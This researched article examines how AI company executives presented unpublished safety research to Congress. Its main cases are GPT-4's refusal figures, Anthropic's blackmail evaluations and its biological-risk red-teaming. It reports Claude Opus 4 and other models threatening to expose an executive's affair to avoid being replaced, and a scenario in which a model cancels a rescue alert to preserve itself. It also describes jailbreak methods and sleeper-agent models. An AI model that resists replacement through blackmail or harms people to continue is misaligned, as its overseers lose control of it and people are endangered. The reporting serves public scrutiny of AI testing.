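# AI company executives citing their firms' unpublished research before Congress

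## How companies' own research reaches Congress

The United States Congress gets much of its knowledge of the most capable AI systems from the companies that build them. Since 2023, executives of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have told members of Congress what their firms found when they tested their own models, consulted outside experts or investigated misuse of their products. The companies often kept the prompts, transcripts and detailed results private. To decide how far to rely on such a finding, a member needs to know how much of the evidence anyone outside the company has seen and how the finding reached Congress, since some channels are public or sworn and others are neither.

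### Hearings

A witness at a committee hearing first submits written testimony. Senate rules generally require it at least a day before the witness speaks, and most committees want it one to three days ahead, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). At the hearing, the witness usually reads a shortened version aloud. Members then ask questions, and some committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness in the first round, which is enough time for a headline finding and perhaps one follow-up.

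After a hearing, members can send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing. Four senators sent questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes his prepared statement, their questions and his replies. Written questions are probably the best of the three routes for anything technical, because the witness can ask the people who ran the test.

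Senate committees must publicly post a transcript or recording of an open meeting within 21 business days, and they can print research material alongside it. There is almost no limit on length, so a company that wanted to submit its test data would have room to do so. The volume for the May 2023 hearing, for example, includes a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, that takes up more than 1,200 pages.

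Whether a witness is under oath depends on the committee. Any senator may administer an oath, but most Senate committees rarely ask for one at hearings on legislation. They use oaths more often at investigative and confirmation hearings. In the House, the committee chair decides (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses, so Altman testified under oath in 2023. Witnesses normally answer later written questions without taking a new oath.

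Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a congressional investigation or review faces up to five years in prison, even if they were not under oath. Perjury carries the same maximum sentence but requires an oath. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that concealing a fact is a crime under section 1001 only if the speaker already had a legal duty to disclose it. The section does not itself require a witness to supply data. An executive who accurately quotes a figure from a badly designed test has therefore broken neither law, and can withhold the test's details unless a committee issues a subpoena, a binding order to testify or hand over documents.

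### Closed forums and private briefings

In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer argued that ordinary hearings were not enough for AI. That autumn he and three colleagues, calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". By the group's count, more than 150 experts took part. The senators described themselves as moderators whose role was to get experts to challenge one another candidly.

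More than 65 senators came to the first forum, on 13 September, to hear 22 guests, including Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. Miller (2023) recorded in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* that the senators could not ask questions and the press could not attend. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who was there, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Schumer told reporters that later forums could be open to the public (Axios, 2023), but all the forums stayed private.

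The public record of the forums consists mainly of participants' written statements. The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with catastrophic risk. Its guests included Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, who led the team that assesses such risks. The two-page *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) lists persuasion, cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own as dangers the team would track. Mądry writes that OpenAI wants to move the debate "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements", but the statement contains no measurements. He may have presented some at the forum, but there is no public transcript to check.

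Private briefings leave even less of a public record. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to House Homeland Security Committee staff on new models with strong hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it briefs congressional staff regularly. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic demonstrated its Mythos model to the committee behind closed doors in May, and that the panel's Democrats asked for a classified session too. The committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) quotes its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, as saying that its roundtables with outside groups "have not been open hearings". Altman was due to brief lawmakers that July on unreleased OpenAI models,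 according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026).

Outsiders learn about these meetings from aides, spokespeople and the members themselves. Forums and briefings do not ordinarily involve an oath, and it is less clear that section 1001 applies to them. According to the Department of Justice manual, the section covers statements of this kind only in an investigation or review under the authority of "any committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress". A committee's formal inquiry plainly fits that description, but a discussion forum or an informal demonstration might not.

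### From a test to a sentence

Much of what executives report through these channels began as an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In a hypothetical example, a company tests how well its new model can break into software. Its engineers write 50 short programs and plant one security flaw in each. They give the model the code of the first program with this prompt: "This program contains a flaw. Write an input that makes it reveal the password file." A script feeds the model's input to the program and records a pass if the program reveals the file.

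The engineers let the model try each of 50 programs ten times and count a program as solved if any try passes. The model solves 31, or 62%. If they had counted only first tries, it would have solved 14, or 28%. Someone then writes in the summary, "In internal testing, the model exploited 62% of security flaws."

That sentence is accurate, but it leaves out the ten tries. It also leaves out that the programs were short and that the prompt told the model there was a flaw to find, which makes the task much easier than searching real software. To learn any of this, a reader needs the underlying data: the programs, the prompt, the scoring rule, the 500 transcripts and the result of each try.

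In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do harmful or unwanted things, to find its weaknesses. Suppose the version of the model that customers will use has safeguards meant to block requests to attack software. The testers pose as a teacher setting an exercise, or ask for the attack in harmless-looking pieces, and after two weeks they have found three ways past the safeguards. The result is a list of failures. A short list can mean that the model is robust or that the testers didn't look hard enough, so a team that finds nothing in one afternoon has shown very little.

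Both results would go into the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to summarise its tests and safeguards. The company writes the card and chooses what to include. An executive preparing for a hearing then condenses this summary further, and a senator hears, "Our newest model can already exploit most of the security flaws we give it."

### Four levels of availability

How far the senator can get behind that last sentence depends on what the company has released, and to whom.

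| Level | Who has the evidence | What a senator would have of the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Published in full | Everyone. Methods and data are public, so an outsider could repeat or reanalyse the work. | The programs, the prompt, the scoring script and all 500 transcripts. A computer scientist at a university could recount them for the senator's staff and come back with the 28%. |
| Published in summary | The company. The findings are public but the underlying data are not. | The system card, with the 62% and perhaps a paragraph on method. Staff could ask how many tries the model had, but could not work out the first-try figure themselves. |
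| Shown privately | The company, and officials, members of Congress or evaluators who saw it under agreed terms. | A closed session in which the company runs the model on one program, or shows some transcripts. The senator has watched it succeed, may not have seen the 19 programs that defeated it, and may not be free to show the material to another expert. |
| Asserted only | The company alone, as far as anyone knows. | The witness's sentence. |

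The levels measure access to the research, not whether its findings are true, because a company can publish a poor test in full or be right about a finding it only asserts. With the published data, an outsider could recount the 500 transcripts but could not run the test again without access to the model.

A company can also have good reasons not to publish everything. The flaws in the invented test are harmless because the engineers planted them. If the model had found real flaws in software that hospitals use, the transcripts would show people how to attack hospitals, and a private showing might be the most a responsible company could offer until someone had fixed the software. That argument is weaker for the scoring rule, because telling the public that the model had ten tries would not help an attacker.

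More public channels often do not give Congress better evidence. A witness testifying under oath on live television can cite a finding that nobody outside the company has checked. In a closed briefing, the company can show real transcripts to staff who know how to interpret them, although the public gets nothing from it.

### Why Congress depends on the companies

Congress has other ways to learn about products already on the market. In April 2026 a counterterrorism research centre showed members of the House Homeland Security Committee how chatbots behave with their safety limits removed. By November government watchdogs had found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced proposals for a terrorist attack in the United States when investigators prompted them, and the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee was preparing hearings, according to CBS News' *Senate AI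 hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. Investigators can test a public chatbot this way without asking the developer for its records.

In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, so anyone who wanted to test it needed the company's agreement. Federal agencies worked with Anthropic to look for vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). President Donald Trump also signed an executive order that year to set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Congress gets the results of the executive branch's own testing second-hand. In its policy roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group urged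 the executive branch to pass on the results of its AI studies promptly.

The companies also hold the logs of what people do with their models. In November 2025, Republican leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic to testify about a partly autonomous Chinese cyber operation. According to the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), their letters drew on findings from Anthropic's own report. Investigators elsewhere could examine the victims' computers, but only Anthropic had a record of what the operators had typed into its model.

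Much of the relevant expertise is also inside the companies. Senator Richard Durbin said at the May 2023 hearing that Congress is "not designed for" innovation and rapid change. Committee staff, who often draft senators' questions, have many other subjects to cover. Logan Graham, who testified for Anthropic in December 2025, heads the company's Frontier Red Team. Someone in that job knows to ask how many tries a model had before it passed an evaluation, but a member of Congress who has never worked on one may not know that the number matters.

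## Testimony that rests on a system card: OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2025

Sam Altman's written testimony for the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 has 50 numbered references, so an aide with a free afternoon could look up most of what he claimed about GPT-4, the new model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before release, that outside experts had red-teamed it, and that it refuses requests for disallowed content "more than 99% of the time". Each statement has a footnote to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which came out that March. (The copy on OpenAI's website starts at page 41, so pages 22 to 24 in his footnotes are now pages 62 to 64.)

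### Six months and 50 experts

In the passage cited in the footnote on the six months, OpenAI says it spent that time on safety work before launching GPT-4 partly because it worried that the release would push competitors to race and lower their safety standards. Altman did not mention that expert forecasters consulted by OpenAI had predicted that waiting another six months would ease the race.

His figure looks right. According to the card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its public release on 14 March 2023. But outsiders can't verify the August date, and calendar time is a poor measure of testing. The card doesn't list the hours spent or the number of staff involved. OpenAI also kept changing the model throughout this period. It ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, after testing similar versions earlier.

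According to the system card, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts, starting in August 2022, in fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. It chose them for their previous research or experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI concedes that this selection probably influenced which risks they looked for. One expert connected GPT-4 to a chemistry search tool and a supplier's catalogue, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The drug was harmless, but the same steps could work for a dangerous compound.

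OpenAI describes the examples in the card as "cherry picked" to illustrate types of harm. The card therefore shows that experts found problems, but not how many prompts they tried, how often GPT-4 failed, or how many of their attacks still worked on the released version. The experts had used early versions and versions with unfinished safeguards.

Altman wrote in his testimony that OpenAI engages outside experts "for feedback" before each release. At the hearing he made a stronger claim, telling the senators that OpenAI engages them for "detailed reviews and independent audits" (Hendrix, 2023, rush *Transcript*). The nearest thing to an audit in the system card is a preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and other resources without human help,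 and found that it could not do so effectively.

But ARC never had the final model. The release version could handle longer texts and solved problems better, and both improvements bear on the abilities ARC was testing. ARC also could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the task to see what it could do at its best. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" about the launched model. Two months before the hearing, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said only that the company was committed to independent auditing and had taken some initial steps. A senator listening to Altman could easily have concluded that the audit had already happened.

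### The 99% refusal rate

The pages Altman cites for the 99% refusal rate do not contain that figure. They have a bar chart, without printed values, of how often GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models behaved incorrectly on a "challenging set of prompts". The 99% may be the value behind one of the bars. OpenAI has revised the card since the hearing (it now mentions DALL·E 3, an image generator released that autumn), so an earlier version might have included the figure. OpenAI published a summary of the refusal test, but the 99% figure is little more than an assertion, despite its footnote.

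Those pages do contain a related claim that Altman also made, that GPT-4 is 82% less likely than its predecessor GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-4* (2023), attributes this figure to "our internal evaluations", a qualifier missing from the testimony. If the 82% and the 99% come from the same test, GPT-4 failed on less than 1% of prompts, and that was 18% of GPT-3.5's failure rate, so GPT-3.5 failed on less than about 5.6%. The 82% improvement would then amount to fewer than five prompts in every hundred.

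OpenAI describes its scoring in general terms. Its staff wrote prompts meant to draw out content in categories such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. Automatic classifiers and human analysts then judged whether the answers contained it. The card omits the prompts, how many there were, and how often the classifiers and humans disagreed. The number of prompts matters because one failure in 200 gives a refusal rate of 99.5%, but the true failure rate could plausibly be almost 3% with a sample that small.

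The choice of prompts matters even more. Imagine a model that answers 1 in 500 blunt requests for harmful content, and 3 in 10 requests that someone has disguised as fiction or split into innocent-looking pieces. Two teams test this same model:

| | Blunt requests | Disguised requests | Requests the model answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1,000 | 20 | 2 + 6 = 8 of 1,020 | 99.2% |
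| Team B | 500 | 500 | 1 + 150 = 151 of 1,000 | 84.9% |

Neither team made a mistake. Team A's figure is probably closer to what happens when ordinary users ask for something forbidden, and Team B's is closer to what happens when people try to get around the safeguards. A senator who hears only "99%" cannot tell which kind of test produced it.

The result also depends on how testers count refusals. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 65 requests, each reworded 25 times. The model refused 95.6% of the 1,625 prompts, but for 27.7% of the requests, it complied at least partly with at least one rewording. The 27.7% figure is much more relevant to someone willing to rephrase a request 25 times.

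OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in GPT-4. The system card includes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, that worked on the launch version. It also warns that OpenAI designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English. The revised copy describes requests for images that GPT-4 refused in English but accepted in Morse code. Altman's testimony says that the models "still have limitations", but nothing in it suggests that the 99% figure could fall sharply with a different set of prompts.

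The test may also have been too close to the training. OpenAI tested content areas that it also targeted in training, and it used prompts from users, red-teamers and other AI models to train GPT-4 to refuse. It withheld further details of how it built its datasets, citing competition and safety, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4 was refusing unfamiliar requests or ones very similar to those it was trained on.

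Altman also said in his spoken statement that GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests than "any other widely deployed model of similar capability". The system card's refusal chart covers only OpenAI's models, so it can't support a claim about competitors.

### What the senators asked about testing

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, told the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to trust us". He wanted independent scientists to have access to AI systems before wide release, as part of a safety evaluation similar to a clinical trial. He also said that a test is less informative when more of its content was in the model's training data. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 had been trained on.

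Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked Altman about independent testing labs that would publish scorecards, like nutrition labels. Altman called it "a great idea". He said that companies should publish their own test results before releasing a model, and that independent audits were also very important. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Altman proposed a licensing agency, a set of safety tests that a model must pass, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. According to Hendrix, Marcus called for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs.

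Altman was less specific about the tests OpenAI had already run. Senator Christopher Coons asked how the company decides a model is safe enough to deploy. Altman replied that a model has to meet "a bar of safety" and mentioned the six months again, but he did not describe the bar.

Senator Mazie Hirono came closest to questioning the 99% figure. She cited Altman's remark that GPT-4 can refuse harmful requests and asked what he considered harmful. He named violent content, encouragement of self-harm, and adult content. She then asked whether a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest that had gone viral would count as harmful. This was a good question because the refusal rate depends on how the company defines "disallowed." If a model writes something harmful that the usage policies don't cover, the rate stays at 99%. Altman answered that generated images should carry a label, and the discussion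 moved on to licensing.

### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic brought Congress a much less comfortable result two years later, when Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, appeared before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records no oath.

*Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Claude had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Clark wrote that in some scenarios Claude threatened to reveal the affair to try to preserve itself. He added that models from every major AI lab behave similarly when tested, and that Anthropic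 had not seen this outside an extreme experiment.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published that May, is more precise. Claude attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement did not. The instructions told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic had built the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the man or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The card does not include the full prompts or the transcripts.

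"In some scenarios" is accurate, but few readers would guess 84% from it. Later in the hearing, Clark said that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it "very occasionally" tries blackmail. He was probably thinking of ordinary use, where blackmail would be rare if it happened at all. The committee heard the mild description without the high test rate.

Five days before the hearing, Anthropic had published a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment*, covering 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email assistant called Alex, and the executive was called Kyle. Anthropic ran the main blackmail scenario 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

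In the same study, Anthropic asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test. Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that Claude was playing along with an obvious fiction, although a model's stated belief is weak evidence of what drives its behaviour.

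The most important addition for outside researchers was the code for the experiments, which Anthropic had not released with the system card. They could already pay to use several of the models, so with the code they could rerun the scenario, change the emails and see whether the result held. The blackmail finding, first published only in summary, was now close to being published in full.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about another scenario in the follow-up, in which Kyle is trapped in a server room and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. He described Alex as an AI that Anthropic had created, although Alex was only a role that existing models played. He asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself and, essentially, kill the human. Clark said that models sometimes take such actions in extreme edge cases, which the company then needs to study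 and publish. He answered "Correct" when Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes.

Representative Neal Dunn, a Republican, had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter. He noted that Claude had made no apparent effort to verify the damaging information before using it. He was concerned that his own computer could turn on him and use his banking data. He asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

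Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this safety research and "publish it openly", increasingly in partnership with the government. He said Americans would hear about such behaviour in American models but not in Chinese ones. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that such a "sleeper agent" could be built. He added that an Anthropic team would need about a month to check one model for it, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

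His doubt seems reasonable. Publication lets other people find and study a problem but doesn't fix it, and Clark offered no evidence that Anthropic had fixed this one. Clark's contrast with China was also too strong. Anthropic's follow-up had just reported how often DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, attempted blackmail, and anyone could download the model and test it further.

In an addendum to his written testimony, Clark reports that a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's private evaluations, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. He argues that such tests should stay out of wide circulation so that developers can't train their models to pass them. That is a fair reason to withhold the questions, but it leaves Congress relying on Anthropic's account of a competitor. The results are also useful to compare with Altman's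 99%, since Anthropic's own models refused only about half of these questions.

Representative Ro Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party verification, even if the third party only checked whether a company met the company's own standards. Clark thought it was too early for this and that government and industry should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year. In 2023, when there were also no agreed tests, Altman had been more willing to endorse compulsory audits.

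### A reassuring number and an alarming one

Altman's 99% and Anthropic's 84% both come from prompts the companies chose themselves. OpenAI asked for forbidden content in ways it had thought of, and Anthropic deliberately built a scenario that left the model only two options. Neither figure estimates how often a model misbehaves in everyday use.

They support different kinds of claim, though, which affects how useful a summary is. A company can show that a model is capable of blackmail with a single scenario in which it happens repeatedly, however contrived, as long as the company says the scenario is contrived. But to show that a model almost always refuses harmful requests, the company has to cover the enormous range of ways people might ask. Seeing the prompts therefore matters more to a reader when the finding is reassuring.

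Checking is also harder. Krishnamoorthi showed the committee that when his staff asked Claude and DeepSeek for a blog post promoting eating disorders, Claude refused and DeepSeek complied. That single prompt proved that DeepSeek would write such a post, but it was little evidence of how often Claude would refuse. Without OpenAI's list of prompts, a Senate office checking the 99% figure in 2023 would have had to write its own and would probably have got a different number.

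## Anthropic's biological-risk study, July 2023

Ten weeks after Altman's appearance, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the same Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he wrote that Anthropic had spent six months with "world-class biosecurity experts" studying whether AI models could help people misuse biology. His main finding was far more alarming than anything Altman had reported, but he described the findings in a single paragraph, "at a very coarse level of detail", and the senators had no document in which to look them up.

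### The finding, the forecast and the requests

According to Amodei, some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialist knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Anthropic and its experts tested whether AI systems of the time could fill in the harder steps, and found that the systems could fill in some, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei repeated this finding under oath but didn't tell the senators how many steps the experts had tested, how often the systems got one right, or who the experts were.

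Showing that the knowledge isn't available elsewhere requires a thorough search that fails to find it. Amodei was less categorical two weeks later on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that some of the missing pieces were "scattered across a bunch of textbooks" and others were in no textbook at all. A model that collects scattered facts mostly saves time for people who could have found them anyway, while one that supplies unwritten know-how might help people who would otherwise have failed.

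Amodei forecast "a substantial risk" that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, unless developers put appropriate safeguards in place. He called this "a straightforward extrapolation". His written evidence for it is a general argument about the pace of AI progress. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, those rates give roughly 6- to 20-fold growth a year, or roughly 30- to 8,000-fold over two to three years.

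That range is very wide, and it describes the inputs to a model rather than its abilities in biology. To forecast the danger, Anthropic also needed to know how quickly successive models were improving on the difficult steps. Amodei said on the podcast that comparing the latest models with earlier ones showed every sign of "a real problem" in two or three years, but he gave no figures for the trend.

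The forecast also changed as he repeated it. In his spoken statement he left out the condition about safeguards, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Later in the hearing he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". He then urged Congress to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". On the podcast he said, "It could be 50-50." Some of this variation is normal in speech, but he told the subcommittee both that models without safeguards posed a substantial risk and that the harm was likely to happen, which is a stronger claim.

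Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the finished models on companies' servers. He also asked it to require new models to pass safety tests and audits, and to fund research on how to test them. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

The biology study mainly supports the testing requirement, since a company that didn't look for this danger could easily miss it. It has much less to do with the supply chain, where Amodei's main concerns were preserving America's lead and keeping the technology away from bad actors. A senator could support the research funding without believing the forecast, because if Anthropic's tests were poor, that was another reason to fund better ones.

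To back up the finding, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had briefed US officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". He didn't name them, or say how many there were or what they had seen. They could have been weapons scientists who had read the transcripts or policy advisers who had seen some slides. Their reaction is some evidence that the results weren't trivial, but it doesn't show that anyone checked them. Amodei offered a more detailed private briefing to any interested senator, who could have asked there for the officials' names.

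### What came out afterwards

*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a blog post Anthropic published the day after the hearing, gave more detail. Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours red-teaming its model with the experts. That is about four working weeks for one person, less than "intensive study" over six months might suggest, although Anthropic's own staff presumably spent much longer. The experts worked without the monitoring and enforcement tools used on the public version, and they learned to jailbreak the model. In most areas the model did not often give expert-level answers, but in others it did. Larger models seemed more capable.

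Anthropic was also more explicit than Amodei had been about the limits of the finding. It thought that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with using the internet alone, and could enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible, but that both effects were "likely small today". It still wanted to run more experiments, including a comparison between models and a search engine. The claim that models offered more than the internet therefore seems to have been a judgement by people who had seen the models' answers, without a measured baseline.

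The post doesn't name the experts or their employer. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified the firm as Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity and research company, and reported that Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings. In December, Gryphon's Rocco Casagrande submitted a statement to the closed Senate forum that Mądry and Kaplan also attended. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023) described red-teaming that began at Anthropic's request and gave several details that Anthropic had left out.

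| | What the public knew by December 2023 | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | More than 150 hours of work with specialists, some with decades of experience | How many experts took part |
| Tasks | Several dozen questions, each asked at least ten times | The questions themselves |
| Scoring | The models answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always | The percentages, what counted as accurate, and who judged it |
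| Older models | Earlier versions did significantly worse in a test of more than a dozen questions, asked 10,000 times | The scores of any version |
| Baseline | Anthropic still wanted to compare models with a search engine | How well people would have done on the same questions without a model |

The missing percentages matter because a model can answer a question correctly "at least sometimes" and still usually get it wrong. If a model is right one time in five, testers who ask ten times have an 89% chance of seeing at least one correct answer, which is enough for the question to count. A novice who asks once will probably get a wrong answer and may not know it.

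Anthropic pointed out that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. In a hypothetical five-step task where no step can be checked, a model that is right 20% of the time at each step completes all five about once in 3,000 attempts, while one that is right 90% of the time succeeds in 59% of attempts. Amodei's phrase "incompletely and unreliably" could describe either model.

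Casagrande's test of older versions is the best public support for Amodei's forecast. Gryphon and the developers simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and the many repetitions make it unlikely that the improvement was a fluke. But without the scores, nobody outside can tell whether accuracy had risen from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 60%, and those would imply very different futures. Casagrande himself called it "a major shortcoming" that nobody had run a large enough comparison to establish how much models would help an attacker. (Anthropic later ran small studies in which some participants had no model, and described them in *Strategic Warning for AI Risk*.)

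### The case for secrecy

Anthropic called the details of its findings "highly sensitive", which is clearly right for much of the material. Attackers would learn from the questions where the difficult steps are, and would get some of the answers from the transcripts. Even scores by topic could help them judge which of a model's answers to trust. The experts had also found ways past the model's safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who testified beside Amodei, told the senators that some research on countermeasures to dangerous AI should be classified and shared only with trusted parties.

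Anthropic could have published a summary of the study's design and results, like the following example, whose figures are all invented. Eight experts wrote 40 questions, and graders who didn't know where the answers came from marked ten answers to each. The model was right 23% of the time, its predecessor 9%, and biology graduates with a search engine 19%. A senator would learn from this that the model was improving fast but was barely ahead of biology graduates using a search engine. An attacker would also learn that models were worth trying, but Amodei had already said so at a public hearing.

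Casagrande's statement shows that at least some of this was safe to release. He presented it as a summary of "what can be shared publicly", and it includes the rough number of questions, the number of repeats and the comparison with older models. OpenAI later published some of its early work on testing for biological risk, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, partly because it thought sharing methods could help other researchers. Anthropic could probably have given the Senate a page of such details in July 2023 at little risk.

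Such a page would still not show whether the experts had asked the right questions. An independent reviewer would have to see the sensitive material and publish a verdict on that under their own name. Anthropic called in its post for impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations, so it accepted the principle of independent review.

Private demonstrations are a poor substitute for published research. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande briefing White House officials with a box of test tubes filled according to a chatbot's instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The demonstration couldn't show whether a novice could have used the chatbot's advice.

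### How senators and critics responded

Senator Blumenthal opened the hearing by praising the witnesses' "objective, fact-based views". He added that the most severe biological dangers might be two years away or less. Five senators attended, and none asked Amodei for the data or a comparison with a search engine. Senator Josh Hawley questioned him about Google's stake in Anthropic and the supply of chips from Taiwan.

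Senator Amy Klobuchar asked why researchers needed access to social media companies' data. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and the third witness, said he had negotiated for three years with one large platform, which then backed out. Nobody raised the issue of researchers' access in relation to the Anthropic study they had just heard about.

Blumenthal came closest to questioning Anthropic's test. Late in the hearing, he mentioned a conversation with Amodei about how Anthropic had tested for biological dangers. He contrasted its experts with the graduate students another company had apparently used, and asked whether the law should require qualified testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a great deal of expertise, but warned that a test can seem reliable and later turn out not to be. This was a good moment to ask how Anthropic knew its own test was sound, but Blumenthal moved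 on to military aircraft. He left the record open for two weeks for written questions, but the published volume lists none.

Bengio and Russell both treated AI-assisted biological weapons as a real danger. Neither told the senators that he had seen Anthropic's results, so their agreement did not confirm the study.

Press coverage omitted some of Amodei's caution. Bartz's Reuters article, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, quoted him as saying that AI tools "can fill in some of these steps" but left out the next words, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". The article did report that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that media coverage of such warnings, often featuring the heads of companies and think tanks, had helped to shape policy.

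The most detailed criticism came from the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, whose *Propaganda or Science* (2023) examined the evidence on biological risk behind a policy paper about releasing powerful models openly. 1a3orn rated Anthropic's statements as the best of that evidence, but objected that they rested on data nobody outside the company could see. That goes slightly too far, since Gryphon had done much of the testing and officials had received briefings. But 1a3orn also asked good questions about the baseline, such as whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge on the internet, and what would change if the attacker had textbooks and journal subscriptions as well.

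1a3orn also argued that lack of information might not be the main obstacle to making a weapon, in which case a model that supplied it would add little danger. 1a3orn judged Anthropic's post and the testimony to be "more than zero evidence" but not a sound basis for policy. A reader who replied to 1a3orn agreed that the controlled experiments were missing, but thought 1a3orn had understated the case for risk.

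Some biosecurity specialists had similar doubts. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, told Semafor that a model can't replace the practical wisdom people gain in a laboratory. Her objection directly challenges Amodei's claim, because he had said on the podcast that the missing pieces were largely this kind of unwritten knowledge.

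Casagrande had been sceptical of the models' scientific ability until his team questioned them, and the results surprised him. One colleague with postdoctoral experience found that they could give postdoctoral-level troubleshooting advice. This doesn't show that a novice could carry out the advice in a laboratory, which neither Anthropic nor Gryphon had reported testing. In December 2023, *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* made a related criticism of red-teaming, including Anthropic and Gryphon's. It argued that such work had described how far models lower the cost of an attack only in qualitative terms, when policymakers needed numbers.

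## How the 2023 biological-risk forecast fared

In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would fill in all the missing steps in misusing biology. That period ended in July 2026, so his forecast can now be compared with later evidence.

### What would count as coming true

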